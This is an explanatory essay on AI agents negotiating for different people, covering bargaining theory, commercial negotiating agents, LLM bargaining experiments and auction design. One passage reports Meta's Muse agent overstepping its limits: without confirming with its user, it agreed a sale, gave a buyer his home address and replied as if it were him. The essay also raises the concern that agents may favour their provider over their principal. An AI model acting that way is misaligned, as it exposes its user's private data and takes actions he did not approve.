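# Bargaining between personal AI agents that represent different people

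## What it means for two people's agents to bargain

In bargaining between personal AI agents, two people or firms with partly opposed interests each use software to negotiate the terms. An agent here is an AI system that negotiates, bids or books on someone's behalf, and the person or firm it acts for is its principal. Most agents now run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so they can haggle in ordinary sentences as well as in numbers. The vocabulary comes mostly from earlier work on the economics of bargaining between people.

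Two AI agents are negotiating the price of a used bike, one for the seller and one for the buyer. The seller would accept no less than $40, because a repair shop has already offered her that much. The buyer would pay up to $70, because a dealer across town sells a similar bike at that price. The shop's offer and the dealer's bike are the outside options, meaning what each party gets if the negotiation fails. They determine the reservation prices, which are the lowest price the seller would accept ($40) and the highest the buyer would pay ($70). If the shop raised its offer to $50, the seller's reservation price would also rise to $50, and her agent could hold out for more.

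The surplus is the total gain from a deal, equal to the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, here $30. Any price between $40 and $70 produces the full surplus and affects only how the two split it. At $60, the seller is $20 better off than with the shop and the buyer is $10 better off than at the dealer's. At $45, the seller gains $5 and the buyer gains $25.

Neither side knows the other's reservation price, and this private information is the main reason bargaining is hard. The buyer gains if the counterparty (the person on the other side, or the agent acting for that person) believes he would pay at most $50. The seller gains if the buyer's agent believes she needs at least $55. If both agents stick to these bluffs, there is no sale and the $30 is lost.

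Deals can also fail without any bluffing. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that hold different estimates of what an item is worth to the buyer, and finds that the same fairness rule on both sides can then block a trade. In the bike sale, suppose both principals tell their agents to insist on half the surplus, and both agents know about the shop's $40. The buyer's agent knows his limit is $70, so it will pay up to $55. The seller's agent has inferred from his browsing that he would pay $90, so it estimates the surplus at $50 and holds out for $65. No price satisfies both agents, even though each insists only on half the surplus as it estimates it.

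So far the agents have only had a fixed sum to divide, but they can enlarge it when they have more than one thing to settle. Suppose the seller is moving house and would accept $15 less to have the bike picked up today instead of Saturday, while the buyer would come today for only $5 off. With pickup today, her reservation price falls to $25 and his to $65, so the surplus grows from $30 to $40. A price of $45 today leaves each of them $20 ahead, compared with $15 each at $55 on Saturday. Firms often make such trades. *Capture savings*, a page by Pactum, which sells negotiating agents to large buyers, describes agents that ask suppliers for longer payment terms and offer early-payment discounts or volume commitments in exchange. A supplier short of cash may care far more about the payment date than a retailer does.

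To find the trade, the seller's agent has to reveal that she wants the bike gone today, but the buyer's agent then also learns that she might take $25. This problem comes up in almost every argument about these systems.

### How a negotiating agent works

A negotiator built on a language model needs surprisingly few parts, and the seller's agent could go together in an afternoon.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI models traded the belongings of the company's employees, a model first interviewed each participant for under ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy and what they would pay, and how their agent should behave. The bike seller might answer that she wants to ask $75, would take $40, prefers a pickup today and does not want to seem pushy.

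Software then turns the answers into a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the conversation starts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, treat this prompt as the agent's mandate, like a client's instructions to a broker. A mandate can include hard limits as well as wishes. In Xie's model, a buyer may set a spending cap, and a seller may limit discounts or forbid the use of certain data. The model will probably follow a $40 price floor written in the prompt, but ordinary program code that rejects any sale below $40 enforces the floor whatever the counterparty talks the model into. Xie assumes that code enforces the limits and calls the mandates machine-enforced.

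The agents then bargain in a loop. The software gives an agent the conversation so far, the agent produces a message or an offer, the software passes it on, and the other side replies. This continues until someone accepts, walks away or runs out of turns. Anthropic's version picked agents at random and let each one post an item, make an offer or close a deal. In one exchange over a folding bike, the seller's agent suggested around $75, the buyer's agent pointed to the worn tires and proposed $55, and they settled on $65. The buyer's agent had already said in its opening post that it had up to $100 to spend.

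In that design the language model decides everything, including the price. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025), a bargaining tool for people who sell second-hand goods on the Chinese platform Xianyu, splits each turn into separate jobs. One component works out what the buyer is offering, which takes some care because "20% off" and "$60" can be the same bid. Another tries to anticipate the buyer's next move and picks its own from a list of seven, which includes proposing a price, countering, refusing to go lower and closing the deal. If the move needs a number, the system doesn't leave it to the language model but draws one at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's bottom price. The language model then writes the message in a randomly chosen style of persuasion, such as urgency, humor or a comparison with the market.

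To sell a bike, an agent needs a tool as well as the ability to negotiate. A tool is a function in the surrounding software that the agent can call to commit its principal, by recording the price, taking the payment or confirming the booking. An offer is only text until the agent makes that call and closes the deal, though a court might see it differently.

The remaining design choice is when an agent should consult its principal. In Project Deal, the agents closed deals without going back to anyone, though Anthropic added that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world. Commercial procurement systems have more safeguards. Liang and Xu list approval rules, databases that check costs, procedures for escalating hard cases and human sign-off. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal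 AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, describes a separate system called Sentinel that stands between Muse and the internet, lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential.

Within weeks, a sale on Facebook Marketplace raised the question of which actions count as consequential. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) retells the Guardian's report on Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who had asked Muse to handle his Marketplace sales. When a buyer asked about a keyboard, Muse answered, agreed a price and sent Robb's home address. The buyer wrote from outside the building that he had arrived, and Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing of the sale. Robb had earlier chosen "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time" and assumed that Muse would still check with him before it accepted an offer.

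Meta's David Singleton responded that in similar cases Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb disputes this. He says Muse first raised the sale with him when the buyer was already there (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Which of them is right matters little here, because one tap on "Allow Always" covered answering a question, agreeing a price and giving out a home address. Few people would grant all three permissions if asked about each one separately.

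### From fixed forms to free text

Programs negotiated with one another long before they could hold a conversation. Reid Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) described how computers on a network could divide up work. One machine announces a task, others bid for it, and the first awards the contract to the bidder that looks most suitable. The machines shared a goal, so none could gain by lying. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin dropped that assumption in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They considered machines built by different designers with different goals, and looked for negotiation rules that would make lying pointless. In one of their examples, couriers can swap letters to shorten their rounds, and a courier may gain by hiding a letter.

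Kasbah, which Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes built at the MIT Media Lab in 1996, gave ordinary buyers and sellers agents to bargain for them. A seller entered a desired price, a lowest price and a deadline, and chose how fast the asking price should fall from the desired price to the lowest. The bike seller would have entered $75, $40 and Saturday. From 2010, researchers' programs negotiated against each other in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, typically over several issues and with a time limit. Meanwhile, the public mostly used simpler tools, such as meeting-scheduling software and eBay's automatic bidding.

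These programs exchanged numbers and forms. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained a network to bargain in English, but it needed thousands of human dialogues to learn one narrow game. From 2023, general-purpose language models could haggle with only written instructions. Yao Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play*, had one model sell a balloon to another while a third coached one of the players. Liang and Xu cite a recent competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then held 182,812 negotiations.

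### What people and firms use in late 2026

Large companies have the longest history of using negotiating software, which they use to bargain with suppliers. Fortune (2021) described Pactum's early work for Walmart on what the trade calls the long tail, which is made up of contracts too small to justify a human negotiator's time but worth a lot of money together. A Pactum founder told the magazine that Walmart gained between 2.8% and 6.8% in profitability on each deal the software negotiated. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* later cited Pactum's figures of simultaneous negotiations with 2,000 suppliers and average savings of 3%.

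AI negotiation is now routine in business. Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone all use AI negotiators at scale, and the resulting contracts are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart's system negotiates payment terms and price discounts. Liang and Xu also list Boeing and BP as large buyers that use AI negotiators, from other vendors.

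The savings figures come from the vendor, and it is not obvious what they measure. According to an interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026), most suppliers never face a negotiation because procurement teams lack the capacity. If so, a saving of 3% may largely reflect the benefit of negotiating at all, and it is weak evidence that the software bargains better than a skilled human buyer would. Pactum also reports that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its agent to a human. That is somewhat encouraging, but it also suggests that the agent was bargaining mostly with people, not with suppliers' own agents.

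On resale platforms, the small seller has the software instead. Kong and colleagues report that thousands of individual sellers have tried the bargaining agent FishBargain on Xianyu, where sellers often lose sales because they are away when buyers write. In their tests, a plain language model closed a deal in 55.3% of conversations and the full system in 69.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from the component that reads the buyer's offers, which reached 68.2% by itself.

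FishBargain seems to be good at getting a sale but still fairly poor at getting a high price. Kong and colleagues measure how far the deal price lies above the seller's bottom price, as a share of the distance up to the list price. The plain model reached 4.8% and the full system 15.4%. (The paper describes a higher figure as better for the buyer, but by its own formula it is better for the seller.) At 15.4%, a bike listed at $80 with a bottom price of $40 would sell for about $46, although this buyer would have paid $70. That may be acceptable to a seller who would otherwise have missed the buyer's message.

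Consumer agents are the newest kind. When Meta launched Muse, it told users that the agent can "negotiate on their behalf", according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). By late September people had downloaded it 3 million times. Instinct, a startup, offers an agent that telephones businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*, notes that since August 2 European Union rules have required such systems to disclose that they are not human. Robb's buyer, in Canada, got no such notice and thought throughout that he was writing to Robb. Claude Duet, which Anthropic opened to a waiting list in October (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026), is closer to an office assistant. It sends a morning brief, schedules meetings, carries out tasks and checks with the user before acting on their behalf.

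Many products search and buy without bargaining. A search-and-buy agent for the bike's buyer would scan the listings, find one at $60 and pay $60. It might save him an evening, but the seller wouldn't change the price. The automatic replies that Meta offers to Marketplace sellers do even less. They go out when a buyer asks whether an item is still available, according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers*.

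In *Agents*, an essay on how AI agents may reorganize markets, Choudary (2026) argues that most agents today represent only one side and meet sellers through catalogs, product feeds and websites. A traveler's agent may know that she would leave a day early to get a nonstop flight, but it can do little with that knowledge if the airline only publishes a table of fares, because it has nobody to bargain with. If the airline had an agent too, the two could work out a ticket that nobody had listed. Sellers may not want this, at least not yet. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site. The job site Indeed, which has one agent for applicants and another for employers, paused automatic applications after employers complained.

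An agent may face a price list, a human being or another agent. In late 2026, facing another agent is still the rarest of these outside experiments, and its rules are the least settled. There are three competing positions on what those rules should be. The first is to let agents haggle freely, because negotiators that cost almost nothing and never tire will find deals that people now miss. The second is to replace haggling with a mechanism, a fixed set of rules that turns the parties' reports or bids into an outcome and payments, so that neither bluffing nor having a cleverer agent brings any advantage. The third is to allow haggling but hold each agent to the duties that a lawyer or broker owes a client, above all loyalty and confidentiality.

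## The case for letting agents haggle freely

The argument for free haggling starts with deals that people don't make because finding the other party, agreeing on terms and writing them down would cost more than the deal is worth. Agents can do all three for very little money. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, takes this idea furthest in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma wants fewer diesel trucks on its street. Nobody would organize a negotiation over a few dollars per truck without agents, but here the residents' agents quote an entry fee, and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of a detour. If the detour costs $6, the truck's agent will pay a $4 fee but will send the truck around to avoid a $9 one.

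### Coase's farmer and rancher

The economics behind this goes back at least to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which considers a farmer whose neighbor's cattle trample her crops. She gains $2 from planting a piece of land, because the crop is worth $12 and costs $10 to farm. The cattle destroy $3 of the crop, and the law makes the rancher pay for that. He would rather pay her anything under $3 to leave the land unplanted, and she would accept anything over $2. The deal creates a surplus of $1, so they make it and the land stays unplanted.

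If the law lets cattle roam, planting would cost the farmer $10 and yield only $9 in crop sales, so she leaves the land empty without any payment. The land is used the same way under either law, and the law affects only who is richer. Coase added that where the payment falls between $2 and $3 depends on the "shrewdness" of the two bargainers.

The argument requires the law to settle who holds which right, since otherwise nobody knows who has to pay whom, and it requires bargaining to cost nothing. If a meeting and a contract cost $1.50, the farmer and the rancher won't bother with a deal worth $1, and the farmer will keep planting a crop that the cattle trample. An agent that could settle the matter for a few cents would make the deal worthwhile, which is why people cite Coase so often in this debate.

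Krier accepts that easy bargaining doesn't solve every problem. A poor farmer may sell her rights for little because she needs cash now, so it matters who holds which rights at the start. He would leave that allocation to existing law and democratic politics. He also worries about holdouts, since a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street can face an absurd price from each of them. His remedy is a club in which the homeowners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price, so he argues that a homeowner who inflates their figure gains nothing and risks losing the deal.

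The club can reward an owner for overstating the least she would accept. Suppose three owners would accept $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000. If all three must consent and all receive the same amount, the club has to ask for $3,000 each, or $9,000 in total. If the developer would go up to $12,000, the third owner can enter $4,000 and collect it, because her figure sets the price. The club may still be a good idea, but it is a mechanism rather than free haggling, and it needs better rules.

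Some problems would remain even if perfectly loyal agents could negotiate freely. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps its savings, while the harm spreads through the product market to its rivals. The total losses are large, but each rival loses too little to start a negotiation, and automating remains each firm's best choice whatever the others do. This is a serious objection to Krier's hopes that bargaining can address pollution and other problems involving thousands of parties. It is a weak objection to haggling over a bike, because the two people affected are the two who bargain.

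### The Coasean Singularity and its costs

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (five economists, one of whom works at Amazon), applies the same reasoning to ordinary markets. The economists expect agents to take over work that people now do themselves or pay a broker to do, such as collecting quotes. They also expect people to attempt things they would otherwise have skipped, and think this effect may matter more. For example, someone who would never call twelve plumbers about a dripping tap might let an agent do it.

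Agents would also relieve people of the pressure to finish a negotiation, because haggling would take up computing power instead of their time. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts haggling over a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and keeps many such conversations going at once.

They are less sure that markets as a whole would improve, and they call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. One problem they foresee is congestion. Suppose 1,000 people each want a bike and 1,000 others are each selling one, and every buyer's agent opens talks with 50 sellers. The average seller then has 50 negotiations, at least 49 of which end without a sale. If she reads the messages herself, she is worse off than when writing to her took some effort. Employers already have this problem with AI-written job applications, which take little effort to send and are hard to tell apart. *An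 Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) raises the possibility that congestion would cancel all the gains from easier search.

A small charge per message would help, because buyers would then contact only sellers they were seriously considering. Shahidi and colleagues point to a similar charge from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites and lets their owners bill AI agents for visits.

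Their other main worry is that sellers who face sharper buyers may try harder to make offers difficult to compare, for example by moving part of the price into fees. The internet mostly failed to make prices converge, though economists once expected it to. Agents could even widen the differences, because a seller can charge more when a buyer's agent has found the one bike that suits him unusually well. A firm that learns each customer's tastes can also set personal prices, and trade may then become more efficient without the customers gaining anything.

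### What two capable hagglers should agree on

Making bargaining easier does not determine how the two sides divide the gain. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people could expect if they were highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He required that no other deal be better for both of them, that they gain equally when their positions are symmetrical, and that removing options they would not have chosen leave the result unchanged. The only deal that meets all these conditions is the one with the highest product of the two gains, each measured from what that side would get without a deal.

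In the bike sale, the seller would take $40 and the buyer would pay $70. At a price of $60, the seller gains $20 and the buyer gains $10, and the product of their gains is 200. At $55 each gains $15 and the product is 225, the highest possible, so $55 is the Nash price. Suppose the dealer across town then cuts his price from $70 to $60. That offer is worth $10 to the buyer, so his reservation price falls to $60. The Nash price falls to $50, which saves the buyer $5 on the seller's bike without a visit to the dealer.

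When the parties swap goods without money, their gains need not be equal. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, and the product of their gains, 60, is higher than for any other swap. Each person's satisfaction has its own scale, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better.

Nash described the result of bargaining but not the haggling that leads to it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each refusal delays any agreement. A discount factor measures how much value a payoff loses with each round of delay. At 0.9, a dollar gained one round later is worth 90 cents now.

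Suppose the seller proposes first and has a discount factor of 0.9, while the buyer's is 0.8. Let s be her share of the surplus when she proposes, and b his share when he does. She has to offer him only what refusing and proposing next would be worth to him, so 1 − s = 0.8b. The same holds when he proposes, so 1 − b = 0.9s. Solving these gives s = 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%. The seller therefore gets about $21.40 of the $30 surplus, and the price is about $61. In general, if d1 is the proposer's discount factor and d2 the responder's, the proposer gets (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2) of the surplus.

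The more patient side gets a better price because the other side loses more from each refusal and will accept a worse price to avoid one. The buyer could turn down $61 and propose about $59 in the next round, but the delay would make that price worth no more to him than $61 now. Both sides can work this out in advance, so in theory they agree in the first round. The table shows how the price moves when the seller proposes first.

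| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Seller's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% | $61.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% | $50.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | $55.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | $55.08 |

As both sides become very patient, the price approaches the $55 given by Nash's solution. An agent that never tires therefore helps its principal most while the other side still haggles in person. Much of that advantage disappears once both sides have agents, though a principal who needs a bike by Monday still has a reason to settle quickly.

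The theory can also give absurd answers. Rubinstein solved a version in which each round costs a fixed amount instead of a percentage. If the seller's agent spends 2 cents on computing per round and the buyer's agent spends 1 cent, a seller who proposes first sells at $40.01, a gain of 1 cent. People do not bargain like this. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave human players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, shaped the results, and that players tended to refuse unfair offers.

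Prompt agreement is not guaranteed either. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) showed that patient, rational and fully informed players can still delay agreement if their actions during the dispute affect what they earn in the meantime, as when a union can strike during wage talks. Real hagglers also do not know the worst price the other side would accept. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under such uncertainty, no procedure can generally guarantee that every worthwhile deal is made without money from outside the deal.

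### Nine language models negotiate supply contracts

Liang and Xu tested how close language models come to the theoretical result when one side has private information. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40. The buyer knows which, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The best contract yields an expected joint profit of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

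The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and could add a message to each offer. Their prompts contained the payoff formulas, both sides' discount factors and an instruction never to accept a loss, but did not explain the best strategy. If the agents failed to agree, both got nothing.

Liang and Xu used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from older, cheaper ones such as GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the main part of the experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The 16 conditions combined high or low demand, buyer or seller opening, and four pairs of discount factors. Each of the nine models repeated each condition 15 times, which made 2,160 negotiations. Another 7,680 negotiations varied the set-up, for example by pairing different models or removing the messages.

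In the main part, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting. The strongest tier of models captured 98.9% of that surplus and the weakest 91.0%. Most of the lost surplus came from deals for the wrong quantity, and about a quarter came from failed negotiations.

The models were slow, however, taking an average of 2.98 rounds to negotiate, against 1.25 in theory. In theory, a buyer who opens gets a deal at once. A seller who opens should make an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so that a refusal reveals low demand and the two sides can agree in the second round. The models acting as sellers mostly opened more crudely, with offers that averaged 60.5 units. This was almost exactly halfway between the two levels of demand and suited neither type of buyer.

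Under the rules of the game, each extra round reduced the value of a deal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first, and with 0.4, only 16%. After discounting, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible surplus, while ideal players would have kept 96.4%. Delay alone reduced the agents' share by 21 to 34 percentage points, depending on the discount factors. It also eliminated the advantage of the strongest models, which bargained longest. They kept 65.3%, and the weakest kept 65.4%.

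The discount factors that produced this one-third loss were numbers in a prompt. Liang and Xu treat them as a stress test, so the figure shouldn't be read as the value lost in real trade. When software exchanges the offers, a round takes seconds, and three rounds take hardly longer than one. The loss becomes real if a manager has to approve each offer and a round takes two days. In a separate run that didn't mention discounting, the agents took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39 and captured about the same surplus before discounting.

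More patient agents got a larger share of the surplus, as Rubinstein predicted, but the effect was weaker than in his theory. When the buyer was much more patient than the seller, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 91% of the surplus, and the agents settled on 71%. When the seller was much more patient, theory predicted 13% for the buyer, and the agents settled on 40%. Language models seem to lean toward an even split, as people do.

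A principal can also choose how patient the agent should act. When the buyer's true discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt gave a lower one, which is the opposite of what Rubinstein's formula suggests. As sellers, all nine did best when the prompt gave the true figure. A principal who wants to set an agent's patience strategically should probably test the particular model first.

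### From more deals to better-off people

A high rate of agreement shows that agents can close deals, but not that those deals are good for their principals. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite explicit instructions not to. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 36.2%. The middle tier did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the strongest tier never did. This problem is likely to fade as people stop using weak models, and a program that checks the profit before signing would catch these contracts anyway.

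The most useful experiment on people is *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), which put 243 participants into groups of three to trade colored chips worth different amounts to each player. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Google model. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate acted without asking. Players could always ignore the help and make their own move.

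Groups without AI captured 53.7% of the possible gain, and access to a delegate seemed to raise this by about 8 percentage points. The advisor and the coach made no detectable difference. The evidence for the delegate's effect is suggestive at best, because the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help, and the groups without AI came from an earlier study.

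Zhu and colleagues blame what they call a human filter. The model proposed better trades than the players did, but players with an advisor often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious swaps that looked even. The time limit may explain part of this, because the model took about 11 of the 60 seconds players had per turn, which left them less time to consider its advice.

Counterparties who made their own moves ended up with 21.6% more surplus, apparently because the delegates proposed better trades. The delegates therefore did not gain by exploiting the other players, which is encouraging for free haggling because a common fear is that people without agents will lose what others gain. Yet only 19% of participants said they would choose the delegate again, while 44% preferred the advisor. People may refuse the kind of help that works, and a few may be right to, because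 the software in this game had the exact value of each chip to its principal, and no agent has that information about a home or a job.

### Whether competition keeps agents loyal

An agent may also harm the person it represents to benefit the company that built it. Krier argues that if switching providers takes almost no money or effort, parasitic agents "get quickly identified and abandoned", and competition pushes the remaining ones to be loyal.

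Collina, Goel and colleagues formalize this hope in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025). They consider a user who consults several AI models, none of which fully shares her goals, and assume that some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to her own. Suppose one provider earns a $10 commission whenever its user closes a deal, so it favors closing, and another favors holding out just as strongly. The average of the two has no bias. Anything that helps the user must then also help at least one provider, which has a reason to offer it. Under certain conditions, she does about as well as she would with a perfectly loyal model. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different goals, if companies can tailor their models to each user.

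The assumption may well fail for bargaining agents. If every provider earns a commission on completed deals, they all favor closing, and no mix of their interests matches those of a user who should walk away. In one version of the theory, the user works with a single provider and must first find out how well each would serve her. That is difficult for someone selling one bike, because she sees only one price and can hardly tell whether another agent would have got $5 more. The theory also concerns advice to a user who then acts herself, so it does not directly cover an agent that negotiates with another person's agent.

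Switching agents may not be easy either. Krier wants an agent to learn its principal's tastes over many conversations, so a principal who switches has to start again unless the new agent can get that knowledge. He says users should control that knowledge, but competition alone won't make a provider hand it over.

Even users who want to switch agents may be unable to. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the user brings along from one that a shopping site lends out. The lent agent is convenient and knows the site well, but it may steer customers toward whatever the site wants to sell. LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon. If sites can block outside agents, their customers can choose only among the agents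 that the sites allow.

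## The case for replacing haggling with auctions and matching rules

Haggling rewards bluffing, which can prevent sales that would benefit both sides. Economists who design markets would rather change the rules than build agents that bluff better. They look for truthful mechanisms, rules under which no party can gain by misreporting what it wants. An agent could then report its principal's real figures.

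Some large markets already use auctions or matching rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites successes of market design such as the auctions that allocate radio frequencies and the systems that assign medical residents to hospitals and children to schools.

### A price the winner cannot lower

Suppose three agents want the same concert ticket, for people who would pay up to $120, $90 and $60. Each agent sends one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If each agent bids the most its person would pay, the first person gets the ticket for $90 and is $30 better off.

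Her agent can't lower the price by shading, which means bidding less than the ticket is worth to her. It would still win and pay $90 if it bid $95, but if it bid $85 it would lose a ticket that would have left her $30 ahead. Inflating a bid doesn't help either, because the second agent could win by bidding $130, but its principal would then pay $120 for a ticket worth $90 to him.

The economist William Vickrey published this argument in 1961. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge 2026), a survey of trading rules from stock exchanges to AI agents, explains in general terms that a bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but never the price she pays. An agent therefore doesn't need to predict what its rivals will do, and a sophisticated agent has no advantage over one that simply bids the figure its principal gives it.

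In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so an agent that bids the full amount it values the ticket at gains nothing by winning. The agent with $120 to spend would like to bid just over the second agent's limit of $90, but it has to guess that limit. If it guesses $80 and the second agent bids $85, the ticket goes to someone who values it $30 less.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) argues that such mistakes waste less value than economists fear. In its simulations of markets where AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt, the losses are often much smaller than the theoretical worst case. On this view, a simple first-price auction already captures most of the available value. This is a reasonable defense of the auction's efficiency, but an agent that shades its bids skillfully still pays less than one that shades them badly, so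 someone who worries about unequal agents would still prefer the second-price rule.

Bidders do not always see that bidding their true value is their best strategy, and people often misbid in sealed second-price auctions. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which tests language models in the same auction formats, notes that people do better when the price rises on a clock and they only decide when to drop out. In the ticket example, the second agent drops out at $90 and the first buys the ticket at that price.

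### When the operator cheats

The second-price rule protects bidders from one another but not from the operator, the person or platform that runs the auction. After seeing a top bid of $120, the operator can falsely claim that the next highest was $119, and the winner has no way to tell. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, though the runner-up had sometimes bid much less. It also cites an industry newsletter's report that online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids came in.

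Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the operator cannot profit by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder would detect. They prove that when bidders have independent valuations, no revenue-maximizing auction can at once be credible, take only one round, and make honest bidding the best strategy. A sealed first-price auction takes one round and is credible, because the winner pays their own bid and the operator can't fake it, but bidders do better by bidding less than their true valuations. A sealed second-price auction takes one round and makes honest bidding the best strategy, but it isn't credible. An ascending auction is credible and makes honest bidding the best strategy, but it needs many rounds.

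The ascending auction is credible because fake bids are risky. An operator who invents a rival bid of $115 might push the price past what the real bidder will pay and leave the ticket unsold. If the seller has set the minimum price well, that risk outweighs the possible gain.

Ascending auctions suit personal agents. Many rounds are a nuisance for people and impossible for advertising auctions that finish in milliseconds, but software agents can get through a hundred price steps in a few minutes. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) strengthens the case for the ascending format. It shows that when the seller has private information about her own cost, even the revenue-maximizing first-price auction stops being credible, while an ascending auction can remain credible.

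Cryptography can help where speed matters. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) proposes a design in which each agent first sends a digitally sealed bid that nobody else can read and that the agent cannot change later. The agents open their bids only after the operator has forwarded all the sealed bids to all the bidders.

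The operator can no longer invent a bid after seeing the real ones, but it can plant fake bids in advance and open only those that suit it. Suppose it plants $100, $110 and $130. When the real bids turn out to be $120, $90 and $60, it opens the first two fakes, leaves the third sealed and charges the winner $110 instead of $90. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore add a fine for leaving a bid sealed, which goes to the winner. A $50 fine would turn the operator's $20 gain into a $30 loss. They prove that a large enough fine removes the incentive to cheat when very high valuations are rare enough, though not for every pattern of valuations.

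### One buyer and one seller

None of this helps the bike seller, who has only one buyer. The seller and the buyer both have something to hide, unlike in a ticket auction, where only the buyers do.

A designer could try the same trick on both of them. The buyer pays the lowest figure he could have reported and still got the bike, which is the seller's $40. The seller receives the highest figure she could have reported and still sold it, which is the buyer's $70. Neither report affects the price its own side faces, so both agents report honestly and every worthwhile sale goes through. But the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $70, and somebody has to supply the missing $30. (Economists call such charges pivot payments.)

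The revelation principle shows that a truthful mechanism can match the result of any haggling in which each side uses its best strategy against the other's. If both sides instead confidentially gave a computer their real reservation prices, and the computer played the same strategies for them, the outcome would be the same. Neither side could gain by lying to the computer, because the lie would amount to playing a different strategy, and the side would already have been using that strategy if it were better. Checking every possible procedure is therefore unnecessary. If no truthful mechanism can avoid the subsidy, then several rounds of offers or some cleverer procedure can't avoid it either.

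Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used this principle to find out how well any procedure can work. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single item, under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own reservation price and treats the other's as a random draw from some range, in which every value is possible.
- The two draws are independent, and the two ranges overlap.
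- Both sides care only about their average gain and do not mind risk.
- Either side can stay out if, knowing its own reservation price, it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can produce a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

The standard example shows how much gets lost. The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c (their reservation prices) are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both sides name a price simultaneously. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two prices, and otherwise they don't trade. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found that in equilibrium the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

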